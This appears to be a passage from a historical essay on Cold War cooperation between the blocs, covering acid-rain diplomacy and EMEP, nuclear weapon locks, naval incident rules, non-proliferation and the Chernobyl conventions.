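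Part of that argument, as Dayé (2018) summarises it in *Rindzevičiūtė*, a review of the book, is that policy scientists had lost faith in firm predictions, and that if neither side knew the answer to a global problem, each had a reason to listen to the other. Dayé finds this very plausible but not fully worked out. McDonald had reason to credit his own institute, but he found little evidence that what individuals learned there systematically reached policymakers in any member country.

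Some effects may instead have come through the later careers of IIASA's scientists. scilog, the magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, gives the example of Petr Aven, a Soviet economist who worked at IIASA in the 1980s and helped lead the economic transformation of the 1990s. But people the Soviet authorities trusted to go to Vienna were already likely to do well at home, so their success does not show how much IIASA contributed.

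The Soviet state controlled which of its scientists could travel, so these contacts excluded many independent scientists and included some intelligence officers. But this control also meant that the Soviet scientists whom Westerners met tended to be people their government would listen to. Velikhov was able to get American seismometers into Kazakhstan. Sakharov was braver than Velikhov and had been right about a good deal, but he could not have arranged this from exile in Gorky.

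## The 1979 convention on air pollution across borders

On 13 November 1979, more than 30 governments from both blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Six weeks later, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. The United States cut back its environmental agreement with Moscow, but work under the convention continued. The Soviet Union was the first country to ratify it, in May 1980, and in 1985 members from both blocs agreed to binding cuts in sulphur pollution.

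### How Scandinavian scientists traced the acid

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when they burn. In the air this gas slowly turns into sulphuric acid, while nitrogen oxides from furnaces and engines turn into nitric acid. Wind can carry this pollution hundreds of kilometres before it reaches the ground, often in rain or snow. Much of Scandinavia has thin soil with little lime to neutralise acid, so many lakes became acidic and lost their fish. Elsewhere in Europe, power companies had often dealt with local smoke by building taller chimneys, which spread it farther.

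The first evidence came from stations that Swedish scientists used to measure how much nitrogen the rain supplied to soils. From about 1955 these stations recorded the chemistry of rain across much of Europe. According to *A chronology of global air quality*, the records showed acidity and sulphate rising steadily through the 1950s and 1960s. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that sulphur from Britain, Germany, France and Poland was responsible. Much of the Swedish response was critical, because scientists still understood little of the chemistry.

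Acidic rain in Sweden did not by itself show where the acid came from. Cyrill Brosset, a chemist in Gothenburg, found that soot and ammonium sulphate arrived in episodes, when the air was coming from the continent. In a later project, Nordic scientists took measurements on the ground and from aircraft, and followed substances released into the air for 500 to 1,000 km. Hov and Grennfelt (2025) recount in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* that the project's scientific leader, Brynjulf Ottar, had previously run Norwegian military research on how war gases spread.

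In the 1970s the OECD, an organisation of Western industrial countries, extended the study to much of Western Europe and confirmed that countries were measurably polluting one another's air. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, a law review article, reports that 70% to 80% of the acid falling on Sweden came from abroad. Some of it came from Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which did not belong to the OECD.

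### Brezhnev's conferences and the Nordic treaty

Thirty-five states, from both blocs and outside them, promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to cooperate on security, human rights and economic matters, including the environment. Late that year Brezhnev proposed a series of high-level European conferences, one of them on the environment. Several Western governments dismissed the proposal as propaganda from a state that was violating the human rights provisions it had just accepted.

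*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) contains recollections from the negotiators. Valentin Sokolovsky, a senior Soviet negotiator, writes that Soviet experts looked for a subject the West could not easily refuse and chose acid rain because the Scandinavians cared about it so much. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish diplomat, also doubts that strong environmental views motivated the Soviet proposal, and adds that few Western governments had urgent environmental aims either. Both blocs wanted something to keep talking about, and air pollution seemed unlikely to affect the military balance.

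The Soviet Union stood to gain from cleaner air, because Europe's winds blow mostly from the west. A Soviet institute estimated that several times as much acid entered the European part of the country as left it westwards, and that the damage to farming exceeded $150 million a year. The estimate suited Soviet diplomacy, but later measurements support the general finding that more acid came in than went out.

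When Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's environment minister, visited the Soviet Union in early 1978, the two governments agreed that Norway would propose a treaty and win over the other Nordic countries, while the Soviet Union would bring its allies. Norway took the lead in public because Western European governments were likely to reject any Soviet proposal.

The negotiations took place in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body whose members included countries from both blocs, among them the United States and Canada. It already had a working party on air pollution, and unlike the OECD, it could bring the Eastern countries into the talks.

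Britain, France and West Germany resisted. The British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all, a position that became harder to defend when a new European monitoring network produced its first results in late 1978. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1979)483* (1979) records that the Soviet Union and its allies strongly opposed letting the European Economic Community join as a party, but the West won that argument. The Soviets wanted a summit but got a meeting of ministers.

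The resulting treaty required very little. Members had to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it gradually "as far as possible". The Nordic countries had wanted specific cuts, but most Western governments did not trust the East to carry them out, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia were unsure they could. The Nordic countries also failed to get a clause providing for later protocols, supplementary treaties that might have contained such cuts. Governments agreed to share information and keep the monitoring network going.

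### EMEP and the missing Soviet map

The network, EMEP, had started in 1977. The historian Rothschild (2016) traces it to a Norwegian proposal and calls it the first concrete collaboration between the blocs after Helsinki. A laboratory in Norway coordinated the chemical measurements, and two centres, in Oslo and Moscow, modelled how the wind carried the pollution. The organisers had laboratories in different countries test their methods against one another to make the measurements comparable. Western experts had trouble getting permission to visit some Eastern stations, and the Moscow centre could buy a modern Western computer only after long negotiations over American export restrictions.

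A model of this kind requires data on where sulphur is released. EMEP divided Europe into grid squares and asked each government for its emissions in each one. The Soviet Union supplied its national total but refused to give figures by square, because a map of emissions would have shown where its heavy industry was. Sokolovsky thinks the United States had similar worries, since it did not commit to providing such data either.

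The Soviets offered to do part of the calculation themselves. The Moscow centre would work out how much sulphur crossed the western border, for each 150 km stretch and at least every six hours, and send Oslo the results. Its model had already been tested on fallout from nuclear explosions. Experts from the Soviet Union, Norway and the United States agreed that the two centres' results could be compared. The arrangement protected the secret but weakened verification. Stations outside the Soviet Union could measure the sulphur that arrived, but foreigners could not check the emissions that Moscow had put into its model. Moscow also did these calculations for its allies until 1991.

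### Who pollutes whom

EMEP's most important product was the source–receptor matrix, a table showing how much of each country's pollution lands on every other country. Suppose country B receives 50 units of sulphur a year, 30 of them from country A, 15 from its own sources and 5 from elsewhere. If A alone cuts its emissions by 30%, B receives 9 units less, a fall of 18%. If B also cuts by 30%, it receives another 4.5 units less, leaving 36.5. The calculation assumes that when a country cuts its emissions, the deposits it causes fall everywhere in the same proportion, which is roughly true of sulphur over a year.

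The real matrix was very uneven. These are some of EMEP's estimates for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce, converted into thousands of tonnes of sulphur:

| Falling on | From Britain | From Norway | From Poland | From Russia | From all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 131.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 191.7 |
| Norway | 13.3 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 74.3 |
| Poland | 8.3 | 0.2 | 226.9 | 2.0 | 389.8 |
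| Russia | 15.3 | 0.8 | 112.6 | 489.9 | 1,406.3 |

Norway produced only 5% of the sulphur that fell on it. Britain sent Norway 13,300 tonnes and got almost nothing back, so Norway had no useful cut to offer in exchange. Russia received far more from Poland than it sent there. Acid rain therefore divided Europe into upwind and downwind countries. Each bloc had both, and the Soviet Union and Norway had a common interest. Hov and Grennfelt note that people called tables of these flows "blame matrices".

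### The 30% protocol

When the convention came into force in 1983, Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every member cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. The West German government had opposed cuts, but it became an important ally after the country's newspapers and magazines began reporting in 1982 that air pollution was killing its forests. The forests did not die on the scale people feared, but the alarm did more to change policy than years of research on Scandinavian lakes.

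Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, recalls that officials meeting in Munich in June 1984 found a 30% cut in sulphur emissions convincing after a simple calculation. Scrubbers, which wash the sulphur out of a power station's smoke, removed 80% to 95% of it, and fitting them to every coal-fired and high-sulphur oil-fired plant would lower most countries' total emissions by about 30%. Nobody had calculated that a cut of this size would save the lakes or the forests.

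The Soviet government accepted the target partly because it expected to exceed it anyway. It had found scrubbers too expensive at a power station in Ryazan, but it was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas, and it planned to cut emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43% between 1980 and 1993. Björkbom suspects that it also hoped supporting the environmental cause would appeal to the Greens and others who opposed NATO's plan to put new American missiles in West Germany.

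The protocol that governments signed in Helsinki in July 1985 let each member cut either its emissions "or their transboundary fluxes", meaning the amount that crossed its borders. This suited the Soviet Union, which could keep secret where its industry was and count only the pollution that reached other countries.

The difference could be large. Suppose country A emits 100 units of sulphur. Half comes from plants near the border, which send 50% of their sulphur into B, and half from plants farther inland, which send 10%. Together they send B 30 units. To cut that flow by 30%, or 9 units, A need only cut the border plants' emissions by 18 units. It could even achieve the same cut without reducing its total emissions, by moving border plants that emit 22.5 units to the inland area. B would benefit equally either way, but people living near the inland plants would not.

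Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists 21 signatories, counting the Soviet Union and its republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia as three. Britain, the United States and Poland did not sign. The British government complained that the protocol took no account of cuts it had made before 1980. It aimed instead for a 30% cut by the end of the 1990s, which Hansard gives as 47% below the 1970 peak. British officials also argued that the 30% figure had no scientific basis, and Björkbom, whose country had proposed it, concedes that they were right.

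### RAINS and critical loads

A flat percentage cut in emissions ignores whether the sulphur falls on Norwegian granite or on lime-rich soil. In the late 1980s the members turned to critical loads. A critical load is the largest deposit of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. Nordic governments paid for workshops on how to estimate these loads, and a Dutch institute combined the results into maps of Europe. Soviet negotiators also favoured the approach because they had decided that identical obligations for every country were unproductive.

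IIASA developed a computer model called RAINS that connected these maps to emissions and costs. In simplified form, it looked for the cheapest set of national emissions that kept deposits within a chosen limit everywhere:

$$\min \sum_i C_i(E_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij}E_i \le D_j \text{ for every area } j$$

Country $i$ emits $E_i$, and $C_i$ is the cost of holding its emissions to that level. The share of those emissions that lands on area $j$ is $a_{ij}$, taken from EMEP's matrix, and the limit for that area is $D_j$.

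In the earlier example, 30% of A's sulphur lands on B. Suppose that B emits 30 units and half of them also land on B. To lower B's load by 9 units, either A must cut 30 units or B must cut 18. If a unit costs the same to remove in both countries, B should make the cut. If it costs twice as much in B, the cut would cost 36 in B and 30 in A, so A should make it. The 1985 protocol would have required both to cut by 30%, whatever the cost.

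The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, used this reasoning to set different emission ceilings for different countries. The ceilings had to be compromises, because some Scandinavian soils are so sensitive that no affordable cut would have brought deposits below their critical loads. Negotiators still bargained over the results, but they could see what each proposal would cost and which areas it would protect. Britain supported this protocol. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 applied the same method to several pollutants at once.

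### How much did the treaty cause?

By 1993 every party to the 1985 protocol had met the target of cutting sulphur emissions by 30%, and together they had cut them by more than half. By 2004 Europe's sulphur emissions were 60% below their 1980 level, and those of the United States and Canada had almost halved.

Much of this would have happened without the protocol. France and other countries had decided to build nuclear power stations after the oil crises of the 1970s. In European Russia emissions fell by 50.3% between 1980 and 1993, but a cut of at least 43% had been planned before the Soviet government signed anything. The collapse of industry after 1989 could easily account for the rest. Some countries outside the protocol made comparable cuts. Britain stopped resisting once the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could open the energy industry to competition. The United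 States acted through its own Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

Most of these doubts come from *Clearing the Air*, and they are more credible because its contributors spent years working on the convention and had good reason to praise it. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, points out that there is no definitive way to assess how effective an environmental treaty is.

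The 1985 target probably caused only a small part of the fall in sulphur emissions, especially in the East, though it did put some pressure on Western governments. The Netherlands, for example, had wanted credit for its earlier cuts, as Britain did, but Canada would not invite it to a meeting of ministers in Ottawa in March 1984 until it showed that it could meet the 30% target. The convention's larger contribution was probably its monitoring network, EMEP, which was running eight years before anyone accepted a binding cut and made it very hard for a government to deny that its sulphur was landing on its neighbours.

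### The convention since the invasion of Ukraine

EMEP's Moscow centre kept its role through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the end of the Soviet Union, but lost it after Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2023 the members voted to replace it with an institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, from the start of 2024, according to UNECE's *Recent developments under the Convention* (2024). TASS's *Russia withdrawing from Protocol to Transboundary Air Pollution Convention* reports that Ukraine proposed the move and all the European delegations supported it. Russia responded by leaving the protocol that finances EMEP, though it remains a party to the convention. The lost money matters little, since Russia's assessed share in 2004 was $59,890, less than 3% of the total.

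*EMEP MSC-East activities* (Travnikov, Garcia Arevalo and colleagues, 2026) describes the new centre's current research on mercury and other toxic pollutants. The members are also revising the Gothenburg Protocol. In December 2025 they agreed to base the calculations on halving the damage to health and ecosystems across the region by 2040, compared with 2015. The United States took part but did not endorse other delegations' statements about methane's role in climate change. According to *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, by the environmental group AirClim, the members have not settled whether "halving" applies to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity, which would greatly affect how much farms have to cut ammonia. AirClim expects no agreement before the end of 2027.

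## Nuclear weapons: safety devices, naval incidents and non-proliferation

The United States and the Soviet Union managed some cooperation even on nuclear weapons, which largely determined the military balance. Cooperation between the blocs was therefore not limited to areas of little military value, such as polio vaccine and sulphur measurements. In the early 1960s American officials let Moscow know about a lock that stops people from arming a bomb without permission. In 1971 and 1972 the two governments agreed on what to do about nuclear accidents and on rules for their warships. They also worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, sometimes more closely than the United States did with its own allies.

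### Telling Moscow about a lock

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Western Europe, some of them on aircraft flown by allied pilots. American control over these weapons was often little more than an armed sentry. The solution was the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorised code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats it guards against, but the original worry was America's allies. Documents published by the National Security Archive mention "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

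President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO countries in Europe until plans for the locks were under way. His order of 6 June, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), committed the government to buying the locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

The same worry applied to Soviet weapons. A missile fired by a Soviet officer without orders would kill as many Americans as one fired on orders, and the American response could start a full nuclear war. Soviet locks would therefore make the United States safer, even if it got nothing in return. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them.

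McNaughton shared the idea of putting combination locks on bombs but gave no blueprints. Soviet engineers did not need them, because they could design a lock themselves once they saw a reason to use one. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its weapons, but it is hard to say how much the American hint contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their officers tightly.

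### Why later locks were harder to share

Early PALs had four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. A thief who could try one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. Later models had longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. If a lock has six digits and allows five guesses, the thief's chance of opening it is 1 in 200,000.

A thief with tools might try to bypass the lock, so designers built later versions into the weapon's interior, where nobody could reach them without breaking something essential. Bellovin quotes a designer who thought bypassing one should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". But an engineer can't explain how to build such a lock without explaining a good deal about the bomb around it.

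The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory on this difference in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A government can share a simple safety device by describing the general idea, but sharing a complex one requires experts from both countries to work closely together. They need a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing its weapon designs. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, identifies technological complexity and mutual trust as the two main factors in Ding's study. The theory explains why an American government could sincerely want a rival's weapons to be safer and still be unable to help.

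Ding's cases include successes and failures. The Soviet Union needed only the idea in the early 1960s, but Russia in the 1990s needed much more, including better ways to protect and account for nuclear material at dozens of sites. American and Russian weapon scientists had met during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, and in 1992 the directors of their main weapons laboratories began visiting one another. The two sides later worked together on the security of nuclear material and, more cautiously, of warheads.

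Contact with China was too limited for this kind of cooperation to last. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a similar exchange in the 1990s, but it collapsed at the end of the decade when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The accusation reflected the weakness Ding identifies in such exchanges, which is that the people best able to discuss warhead safety also have the most secrets to give away.

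After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They paid for fences, other security equipment and training, but did not share permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which uses the locks as a precedent for AI, one reason was that more control over its weapons might encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids helping a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons, and some Pakistanis suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their arsenal.

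The worry about readiness is a serious objection to sharing safety devices in general. If a lock makes an accident half as likely on any given day, but the owner responds by keeping weapons ready to fire on three times as many days, the total risk rises by half. The Soviet Union, however, already had long-range missiles aimed at the United States, so having locks was unlikely to lead it to do anything much more dangerous.

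RAND also argues that earlier contact between experts helped the Soviet case succeed, while the lack of it hindered efforts with China and Pakistan. This explanation fits Russia in the 1990s better than the Soviet Union in 1962. When McNaughton gave his speech, American and Soviet bomb designers had no working relationship and didn't need one.

Work with China later resumed on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and covered topics such as protecting nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. Siegfried Hecker led Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, when the visits to Russia began. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed the official work there, according to NTI (2026),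 although American and Chinese experts held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons but decided for itself what those safeguards should be, so neither had to show the other its warheads.

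The rest of the agreement dealt with warnings. If an accident or an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, the government concerned had to tell the other at once and try to make the weapon harmless. Each had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could create a risk of war, and to announce in advance any missile test that would extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

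No inspector could check any of this. A government planning a surprise attack might even telephone to claim that its first missile was an accident. The claim would be most believable if other evidence supported it, such as radar showing one missile instead of hundreds. Advance notice of tests was easier to check because the other side could watch whether the missile flew at the announced time and place.

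Cheating would also have brought little benefit in ordinary times, because a country that has accidentally launched a missile badly wants its rival to know that it was an accident. A later US–Soviet agreement, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirmed the 1971 commitments and provided for notices through special centres that the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up.

### Rules for warships

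American and Soviet warships followed one another at sea in the 1960s, and their captains sometimes steered at each other to see who would turn away first. Ships bumped each other, aircraft flew very low over decks, and both sides practised attacks on each other's vessels. A collision could have killed sailors on ships that carried nuclear weapons.

The United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each because they kept to practical matters and avoided political publicity. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov and John Warner, the US Navy secretary, signed the agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972, which also produced the first civilian science agreements.

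Under the rules, as FAS describes them, ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and keep a safe distance while spying on it. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots could not do aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. The navies would use international signals to show what they were about to do, and would usually give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

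These rules let both navies keep following and watching each other, and did not limit their ships or weapons. At American insistence, the agreement did not cover submarines shadowing other submarines. The US Navy had the advantage in that contest and did not want to disclose its methods.

Complaints went through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, and delegations from the two navies met every year to review them. The first meeting led to a protocol in May 1973 that banned simulated attacks on non-military ships. Admirals could discuss whether a destroyer had come too close without asking diplomats to settle why it was there.

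The agreement faced a hard test in the spring of 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan. While USS *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked his superiors out of it. He warned that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach of the agreement. The review was also where the navy was supposed to raise such violations.

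The Americans attended the talks but refused to go to the lavish social events outside the capital. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Under Reagan, the entertainment for Soviet visitors became even more frugal. A Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the visitors saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks stayed cordial while the ban on high-level meetings was gradually undoing several of the civilian agreements.

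The arrangement could break down. After the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983, its navy tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In 1985 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dropped all the social events from that year's review, which had seemed a low-risk way to show disapproval. The Soviets pulled out and the June talks did not take place, as the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* complained.

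Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, though some of the fall may reflect calmer years in which the fleets met less often. Better evidence of the agreement's effect is that each side changed specific practices after the other complained. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that if the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

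Incidents continued, however. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, gives Winkler's count of more than 300 since 1972, though this includes encounters with the Chinese navy. The agreement also applied only on the high seas. Although the navies could agree on safe distances, their governments still disagreed about the right of passage through territorial waters. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert that right, and two Soviet warships rammed them.

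The idea still spread, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed such agreements with Moscow. In June 1989 the superpowers reached a wider agreement on dangerous encounters between their armed forces, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990).

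### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text together.

In negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO nuclear force whose ships several allies would own and crew together, and the Soviet government saw this as a way for West Germany to gain some control over nuclear weapons. The treaty became possible once the United States dropped the plan. American bombs could stay on allied soil as long as Americans controlled them, and the new locks on the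 weapons made that control easier to promise.

The superpowers agreed on non-proliferation in 1968, but in 1946 they had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that the Soviets saw the earlier plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, whereas by 1968 each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. This is plausible, but China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the end of the NATO plan also came between the two attempts, and two cases are too few to tell which of these changes mattered.

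Cooperation became more routine after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters of nuclear equipment began meeting in London to agree on stricter conditions for sales. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, write that the Soviet Union regularly argued for tough rules and sided with Washington more often than France, West Germany or Japan did. Those US allies had reactors to sell, whereas the Soviet Union had learned from giving China nuclear help in the 1950s and then seeing it become a nuclear-armed enemy.

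### The test site in the Kalahari

In early July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The site had two drilled shafts, each 750 feet deep, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. The Soviet government told Washington about the site on 6 August. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) describes Brezhnev's message to President Carter, which asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state. Britain's prime minister got a similar letter.

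American officials at first said they had no evidence of a planned test. Their draft reply asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and exact nature (Christopher, 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). An American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July, but it is unclear when anyone in Washington studied the pictures. By 15 August Carter had told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance confirmed the report, according to Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. On 23 August he announced that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives.

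Both governments took some risks. Bidgood and Potter think the Soviet Union probably endangered a spy in South Africa by raising the matter. Washington was ready to upset the South African government, whose help it wanted over Rhodesia and Namibia. The two governments were also competing, and the Soviet press was accusing the West of helping South Africa get the bomb even while Soviet officials worked quietly with the Americans. An American memorandum of 13 August (National Security Archive, 1977) urged immediate action, partly because other countries might otherwise take the matter to the UN Security Council and make it "uncontrollable".

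South Africa did not carry out the test. Bidgood and Potter call the joint effort successful, which is fair if the aim was to stop an explosion that summer. South African officials later said the first test would have been a rehearsal without weapons-grade uranium, because they did not yet have enough. American intelligence agencies judged in 1977 that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it, and Richelson notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that they were right. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s before giving them up.

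American and Soviet officials continued to hold high-level talks about proliferation every six months through much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the invasion of Afghanistan. In Grieco's terms, a new nuclear state would have harmed both superpowers, so preventing one helped both without giving either much of an advantage over the other. Even a government very sensitive to relative gains could accept that. The locks and the naval rules were similar, because an accidental war would have ruined both countries and reducing collisions at sea could not win the Cold War for either.

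The nuclear powers had less success in limiting their own arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty committed them to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race, yet the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. India refused to join, objecting that the treaty barred other countries from having weapons that the nuclear powers kept.

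## Chernobyl and the two nuclear accident conventions of 1986

Early on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. On 26 September, governments from both blocs adopted two conventions in Vienna, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries deal with them. The superpowers had promised in 1971 to warn each other of accidents that might start a war, but the new conventions dealt with accidents that might contaminate a neighbour and were open to any country.

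### From the explosion to the conventions

Chernobyl's operators were using a planned shutdown to test whether a turbine could supply the plant with electricity until the emergency diesel generators started. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a General Accounting Office report to Congress, the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. When the power surged, they could not stop the reactor in time. The surge shattered part of the fuel and shifted the reactor's 1,000-ton cover, and a second explosion threw hot pieces out of the building. On the afternoon of 27 April the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, but did not warn other countries.

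Sweden learned of the accident from its own instruments. Greenwald's *Deadly Meltdown* (1986) reports that technicians at the Forsmark power plant north of Stockholm noticed disturbing signals at 9 a.m. on 28 April. They could not find the source, and managers sent about 800 people away from the site, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) says that the institute received reports at about 10 a.m. and that its emergency task force met half an hour later. Finland had similar readings, and weather data showed the wind had come from the east.

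That evening Tass, the Soviet news agency, announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body in Vienna that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, also only then received official notice.

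The Soviet government was slow to say more. On 1 May the White House reported that it had received a message from Gorbachev but no reply to its offer of help, according to a briefing archived at the Reagan Library (1986). Soviet staff at the IAEA were less formal, and about four days after the accident they asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that could be sprayed on the ground to hold radioactive dust in place. The Americans gave them a company's address, and the Soviets reportedly bought the film.

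In early May the Soviet government invited Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and two nuclear experts to visit. They flew over the damaged plant, and Soviet officials promised to supply information for an international review. Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, 18 days after it happened. He accused Western governments and media of exploiting it, but also proposed an international system for the safe development of nuclear power.

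A week later the IAEA's board called for experts to draft the two agreements. Experts from 62 countries drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

From 25 to 29 August, Soviet experts explained the accident to more than 500 specialists in Vienna. The audience was so large that some had to watch on closed-circuit television, according to Gittus (1986) in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*. Blix called the Soviet report "very frank", and Western governments praised it too, but it was incomplete. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their account of the accident and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them.

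### Why five months were enough

The United States tried between 1981 and 1984 to win support for a convention on emergency help, but many governments thought it would intrude on their own regulation of nuclear safety. The IAEA instead published voluntary guidelines, on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The Soviet Union took little part in writing them and did not follow them after Chernobyl. The experts who drafted the conventions in the summer of 1986 could turn much of this material into treaty language, and the Soviet delay in reporting the accident had given them a good reason to make it binding.

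The contamination had also reached countries in both blocs, many of which could measure it themselves. Poland had run a network for monitoring radioactivity since 1964. Swedish and Finnish stations had already measured the cloud, so the Soviet government could not conceal it the way it had concealed the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for years.

Governments could also see how badly prepared they were. Blix told the IAEA's special session in September that their limits for radioactive iodine in milk differed by a factor of 100. Britain and Sweden accepted up to 2,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per litre, Poland 1,000, Hungary 500, Austria 370 and the West German state of Hesse 20.

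The Soviet government needed to regain credibility. The European Parliament had condemned its failure to provide prompt information, though the General Accounting Office found that criticism softened once Moscow promised a full report. The Soviet Union got more than half of its nuclear electricity from 14 other reactors like the one at Chernobyl, and it planned to build more nuclear plants. It could not easily close those reactors, so it had to persuade its neighbours that it was making them safer.

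Western governments needed Soviet data for the same reason. They knew little about the reactor's design, and IAEA experts had never inspected it, so they could not judge whether the other 14 reactors might also explode. Many of them also had nuclear industries to protect. In the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), the American energy secretary, John Herrington, said that the future of nuclear energy was at stake. He complained that one country had failed to meet its international responsibilities, but the American public also wanted reassurance, which a long quarrel with Moscow would not have provided.

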